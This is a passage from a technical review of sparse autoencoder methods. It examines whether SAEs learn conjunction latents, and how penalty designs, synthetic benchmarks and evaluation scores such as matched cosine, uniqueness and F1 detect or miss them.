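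On the toy dictionaries, this measure would only sometimes distinguish pairs from parts. If the true features are perpendicular and equally strong, the dictionary of fifteen pairs scores 0.5 and the dictionary of eight parts scores 0. In the two-by-two model, however, the pairs and the parts both score 0. The measure also rises with absorption, so a lower score could come from fewer combinations or from less absorption. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the latents of a Matryoshka SAE can still be combinations.

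### Designs tested on language models

In April 2026, Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, proposed a penalty on directions that an SAE could build from simpler ones. A small second SAE, the meta-SAE, learns to reconstruct the main SAE's decoder columns from a much smaller dictionary. The main SAE's loss then includes, for each latent *i*,

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i-\hat{d}_i\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

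where *d*ᵢ is the decoder column, *d̂*ᵢ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of it, and σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. The penalty is close to 1 for a column that the meta-SAE reconstructs well. Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE and five for the meta-SAE.

Levinson tested the method only on language models. On GPT-2 large, the best setting lowered the average absolute correlation between the firing of two latents by 7.5% and raised an automated interpretability score from 0.230 to 0.248, but it also increased reconstruction error by 9.3%. The strongest penalty increased the correlation. On Gemma 2 9B, only one setting clearly improved the interpretability score, and Levinson treats that result as only an indication.

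These measures don't establish that the method removes conjunction latents. If all fifteen colour-shape pairs are equally common, the average absolute correlation between latents is 0.14 for the dictionary of parts and 0.07 for the dictionary of pairs, so the dictionary of pairs would score better. Levinson's examples also involve a different fault. One latent of the ordinary SAE fired on "too" whether it meant "excessively" or "also", and the new method gave each meaning its own latent. The original latent was too broad, whereas a conjunction latent is too narrow because it fires only when both of its features are present.

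The colour-and-shape data would make a useful test because the outcome could depend on the size of the meta-SAE. A meta-SAE with eight latents could build all fifteen pairs from their parts, but it could also copy the eight parts, so the penalty would be the same for a dictionary of pairs and a dictionary of parts. Levinson gave the meta-SAE about 9% as many latents as the main SAE and did not test other sizes.

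Levinson contrasts this method with OrtSAE, a 2025 design by Korznikov and colleagues. OrtSAE divides the dictionary into chunks and directly penalises high cosine similarity between decoder columns in the same chunk. In the two-by-two toy model, its penalty would have the same weakness as Till's.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises overlap between one latent's encoder direction and another's decoder direction to prevent redundant latents, such as several for "dog". It reports results on language models. The penalty would not discourage absorption. In the proof by Chanin and colleagues, the parent's encoder is *f*₀ − δ*f*₁ and the child's decoder is *f*₁ + δ*f*₀, so their dot product is δ − δ = 0 and the penalty is zero for every degree of absorption.

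*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) changes the decoder instead of adding a penalty. An ordinary decoder adds up the contributions of the active latents. The PolySAE decoder also includes terms for the products of two or three activations, so "star" and "coffee" together can add a direction for Starbucks that neither adds alone. The SAE should then need fewer latents reserved for combinations. In the main experiments, on four language models, the new decoder improved the detection of known concepts from a single latent by about 8% on average, with similar reconstruction error.

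The toy data contain no such products, because a red triangle is exactly the sum of red and triangle. PolySAE's extra terms are therefore unnecessary, and setting their coefficients to zero gives an ordinary SAE, which has the same incentive to learn "red triangle" as a single feature. PolySAE could still help with a language model that represents some combinations as more than the sum of their parts, as Koromilas and colleagues argue for "Starbucks". Testing it on synthetic data with both kinds of combination would show whether it separates them.

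## Do the results hold in larger synthetic data?

Most of the experiments in which SAEs merged features used at most fifty true features, and a language model probably represents many thousands. The first larger test came before all of these experiments, in 2022. Lee Sharkey and colleagues at the AI safety company Conjecture reported, with slight surprise, that an SAE with an L1 penalty had recovered nearly all the true features of a synthetic data set. Anders thought their averaged scores might hide a few merged pairs.

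### Correlated features in the 2022 data

The data had twice as many true features as dimensions. Each feature was a random direction and, when active, had a random strength between 0 and 1. The researchers scored an SAE by measuring the cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent, then averaging over features. With one latent per feature, recovery was nearly complete for L1 weights from about 0.03 to 0.3. It stayed nearly complete with up to eight latents per feature, although wider dictionaries needed larger weights, possibly because the loss divided the L1 penalty by the number of latents. Doubling the width therefore halved the penalty on each unit of activation. One of the researchers later regretted this choice, which also prevents direct comparison of these weights with the values of λ in other experiments.

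Anders was right that an average can hide isolated failures. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge repeated the test in *Minor sparse coding update* in early 2023, with 512 true features, eight per dimension, and used the same score. If five pairs of features had merged, so that ten of the 512 features scored 0.71 instead of 1, the average would have fallen only to 0.994.

But the 2022 data may not have contained any strongly correlated pairs. The generator drew one number per feature from a multivariate normal distribution, in which some features' numbers tend to rise and fall together. It converted each number to a value between 0 and 1, lowered the values for later features so that they would fire less often, and used the result as the probability that the feature fired. It then used a separate random draw to determine whether each feature fired, which weakened the correlation.

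Suppose the reduction multiplies each probability by a constant, and two features always get the same value *u*, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of *u*² is 1/3, compared with 1/4 if the values were independent, so the features fire together only a third more often than chance. If each fires on 5% of inputs, 93% of its firings happen without the other. A distribution with a larger variance could raise the joint rate to twice chance at most. In the earlier calculation for a parent and child at λ = 0.1, a conjunction latent had the lower loss only if the child was alone in fewer than 11% of its firings. The good recovery is therefore weak evidence about the pairs Anders had in mind. Conjecture acknowledged that it had not explored different levels of correlation.

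### Sixteen thousand features

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a standard data set with 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions. The feature directions overlap slightly, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.15 between a feature and its nearest neighbour. This generator also starts from correlated, normally distributed numbers, but a feature fires whenever its number passes a threshold set by its firing rate. Because there is no second random draw, the correlation carries over to the firings more directly.

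The generator then arranges 10,880 of the features into 128 trees, each with three levels below the root and four children per parent. A child can fire only when its parent does, siblings never fire together, and a child's strength scales with its parent's. Specified firing rates range from 40% down to 0.05%, and a vector has 34 active features on average. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, to match the situation of SAEs on language models. The 4,096 most frequent features all belong to trees, so the nearest equivalent of a colour and a shape is a pair of features from different trees.

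Such pairs are almost independent. At the standard settings, the correlation between two features' normal numbers is typically about 0.05, positive or negative. If two features each fire on 1% of inputs, a correlation of 0.05 raises the chance that one fires when the other does from 1% to about 1.4%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the setting that controls correlation strength, from 0 to 0.25. However, the generator shrinks all the correlations if any feature's shared part grows too large. With 16,384 features and the standard 25 shared factors, this should happen once the setting passes about 0.13, and the typical correlation would then stay near 0.08. Over the range they tested, latents became slightly worse at detecting features, and the direction scores were mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that superposition and the hierarchy, itself an extreme form of correlation, outweighed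 the effect of these correlations.

They used three main scores for the learned features:

- The matched cosine is the average absolute cosine similarity after Hungarian matching.
- Uniqueness assigns each latent to its closest true feature, then divides the number of different features assigned by the number of latents.
- F1 treats each latent as a detector of its closest feature. It combines precision (the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present) with recall (the share of the feature's firings that the latent catches).

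Matryoshka SAEs had the best matched cosine and F1, although they reconstructed the data poorly. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88, whereas simple classifiers trained on the true labels averaged 0.97. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed the data best but had poor feature scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features, the Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data better, but their feature scores fell. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally well.

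Several of the small-scale results hold here. Lower reconstruction error again did not identify the better dictionary, and nested dictionaries again helped with hierarchical features. An L0 of about 25 worked well for most SAE designs, although the data's true L0 is 34. This fits the toy result that an SAE with too few latents for all the features needs an L0 below the true one. When feature strengths varied widely, L1 SAEs had the best matched cosine, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could not explain. In the earlier calculation, varying strengths increased the loss from merging two features under an L1 penalty. This could contribute to the result, but the experiment did not test it.

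### A test with heavy superposition

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) packed 3,200 random feature directions into 100 dimensions. They argued that earlier synthetic tests were too easy because those tests typically had about two features per dimension. Features fired independently, and an average of 20 were active per input. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data.

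| SAE design | Features recovered, equal firing rates | Features recovered, very unequal firing rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

The first column uses the 0.8 cosine threshold. The three failing designs still explained about 67% of the variance in the first data set. All four designs explained about 71% in the second, where the SAEs found almost only the most frequent features.

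Conjunction latents probably don't cause the failure at equal rates. Each feature fires on 0.625% of inputs, so any given pair occurs once in 25,600 vectors, and a latent for the pair would be useful 160 times less often than a latent for one feature. Merging features also could not reduce an L1 penalty, because none of the four designs uses one.

Overlap between features is a better explanation. If a latent reads along the exact direction of a true feature, the 20 active features add random interference with a standard deviation of about 0.47, while a typical feature has strength 1. On an average input, more than fifty absent features would score above 1. The same calculation for SynthSAEBench gives interference of about 0.21 times a feature's strength, so an absent feature would almost never score as high as a typical active one. The supervised classifiers' high scores on SynthSAEBench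 are consistent with this.

TopK succeeds at equal rates, so an SAE can still learn the directions from such data. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this success to TopK's limit on the number of active latents for each input, which leaves training less room to find alternative representations than a limit averaged over a batch.

Unequal firing rates make conjunctions more plausible. The most frequent features fire on up to 6.3% of inputs, so two of them could fire together on 0.4%, more than a thousand times as often as the rarest features. Till described this imbalance, but here it could help a merged latent only by freeing a place among the active latents. The recovery score can't show whether the SAE learned conjunctions, because conjunction latents and latents unrelated to any feature both fail the 0.8 test.

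### What would a conjunction latent do to each score?

The table applies these scores to small dictionaries with known faults, assuming perpendicular features of equal strength. The first row has one latent per feature. The second adds a latent for one pair, which replaces the two single-feature latents when both features are present. In that row, each of the four features fires independently on 20% of inputs. The third is Till's dictionary, where half of feature 1's firings coincide with feature 2's, and vice versa, and feature 3 has no latent. The fourth is complete absorption in the four-feature experiment, and the last is the dictionary of fifteen colour-shape pairs.

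| Dictionary | Average best cosine | Features above 0.8 | Matched cosine | Uniqueness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per feature | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, plus one pair | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Till's dictionary | 0.67 | 67% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Absorption | 0.93 | 75% | 0.93 | 0.75 or 1.00 | 0.81 or 0.97 |
| All fifteen pairs | 0.71 | 0% | 0.71 | at most 0.53 | 0.33–0.50 |

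Some entries have two values or a range because a conjunction latent is equally close to its two features, and the scores depend on which one the program picks.

The first three scores are perfect even when an SAE has a conjunction latent, as long as it also has a correct latent for every feature. Conjecture used the average best cosine, so its good results for dictionaries with spare latents don't rule out conjunction latents among the spares. A conjunction latent lowers uniqueness, but a duplicate of a correct latent would lower it equally. A conjunction latent also lowers F1, because the single-feature latents miss the inputs that contain both features. But F1 also falls when the SAE has the wrong L0 or when features interfere, so we can't infer a conjunction latent from a low F1.

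A researcher could check for conjunction latents in SynthSAEBench by listing the two true features closest to each latent. Cosine similarities near 0.7 with two features from different trees would suggest a conjunction latent. The average matched cosine can't replace this check, because a dictionary made up entirely of pairs would score 0.71, which is within the range of 0.56 to 0.79 that Chanin (2026) found for 35 SAEs trained on these data in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

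Chanin mainly wanted to test the indirect scores that researchers use on language models, by computing them on SAEs whose true quality is known. One of these scores is sparse probing, which trains a classifier on a few latents to detect a concept. With 16 latents, the classifiers detected single features with over 99% accuracy for almost every SAE, so the score barely separated good SAEs from worse ones. Chanin also trained classifiers to detect conjunctions, such as whether features 17 and 1,098 are both active, because a concept that people name may combine several features.

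A conjunction latent could solve such a task by itself, so an SAE would score higher for learning the latent that the toy experiments treat as a mistake. But the gain may be small. If half of the examples are positive, the negative examples are random, and the rarer feature fires on 1% of inputs, a latent for that feature alone classifies about 99.5% of the examples correctly.

Another score, spurious correlation removal, deals with co-occurrence more directly. The experimenter trains a classifier on data in which two concepts occur together, switches off the latents for the unwanted concept, and measures how much of the bias disappears. Chanin built this test from pairs of features in different trees. At the usual setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs outscored a perfect dictionary, so a good score on a language model is poor evidence that an SAE has separated two co-occurring concepts.

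### Does the matched latent fire?

Cosine similarity describes only a latent's decoder. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a small study by an independent researcher, Bal (2026) checked whether matched latents also fire. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the hidden layer of a toy network that compressed 32 independent features into eight dimensions and stored 22 of them well.

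With *k* = 4, all 22 features had a latent with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90, but two of those latents never fired when their feature appeared alone. With *k* = 13, 18 features met this threshold, and three of their latents failed to fire in that case. The abstract's much higher figure, up to 77%, comes from an earlier run and counts 17 of all 22 matched pairs, including pairs with a similarity below 0.90.

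The two silent matches at *k* = 4 had absolute cosine similarities above 0.999. In both cases, the network had stored two features in opposite directions. A latent for one has a cosine similarity close to −1 with the other, so taking the absolute value counted both as recovered. In the colour-and-shape network, the same rule would count a latent for red as recovering blue. One-to-one matching avoids counting a latent twice. Korznikov and colleagues kept the sign of the similarity.

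However, Bal's test would miss most of the faults in the table because it presents each feature alone. A parent's latent damaged by absorption still fires when the parent appears alone, and single-feature latents still fire on their own features when the SAE also has a conjunction latent. Detecting these faults requires presenting the features together, as Bolik and colleagues did in their union test.

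### Independent features that often occur together

None of the large studies cited here varied how often two otherwise independent features occur together while keeping their separate firing rates fixed. SynthSAEBench comes closest by varying correlation strength, but it adjusts all pairs at once and leaves most of them nearly independent. An experimenter could use its generator to raise the correlation in steps for a few dozen pairs of features from different trees, then inspect the latents for those pairs instead of an average over thousands of features. For two features that each fire on 1% of inputs, a correlation of about 0.87 between the normal variables that determine when they fire would make them share roughly half of their firings. A reader replying to Anders suggested much the same test for the 2022 data.

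Language models provide some indirect evidence. Meta-SAEs, the tool behind Levinson's penalty, often split a latent into parts that people can interpret, as we would expect if the latent combined several features. But the split only shows that one direction is close to a sum of others, not that the language model stores or uses the parts separately. Meta-SAEs are also trained for sparsity, so their parts may be combinations too.
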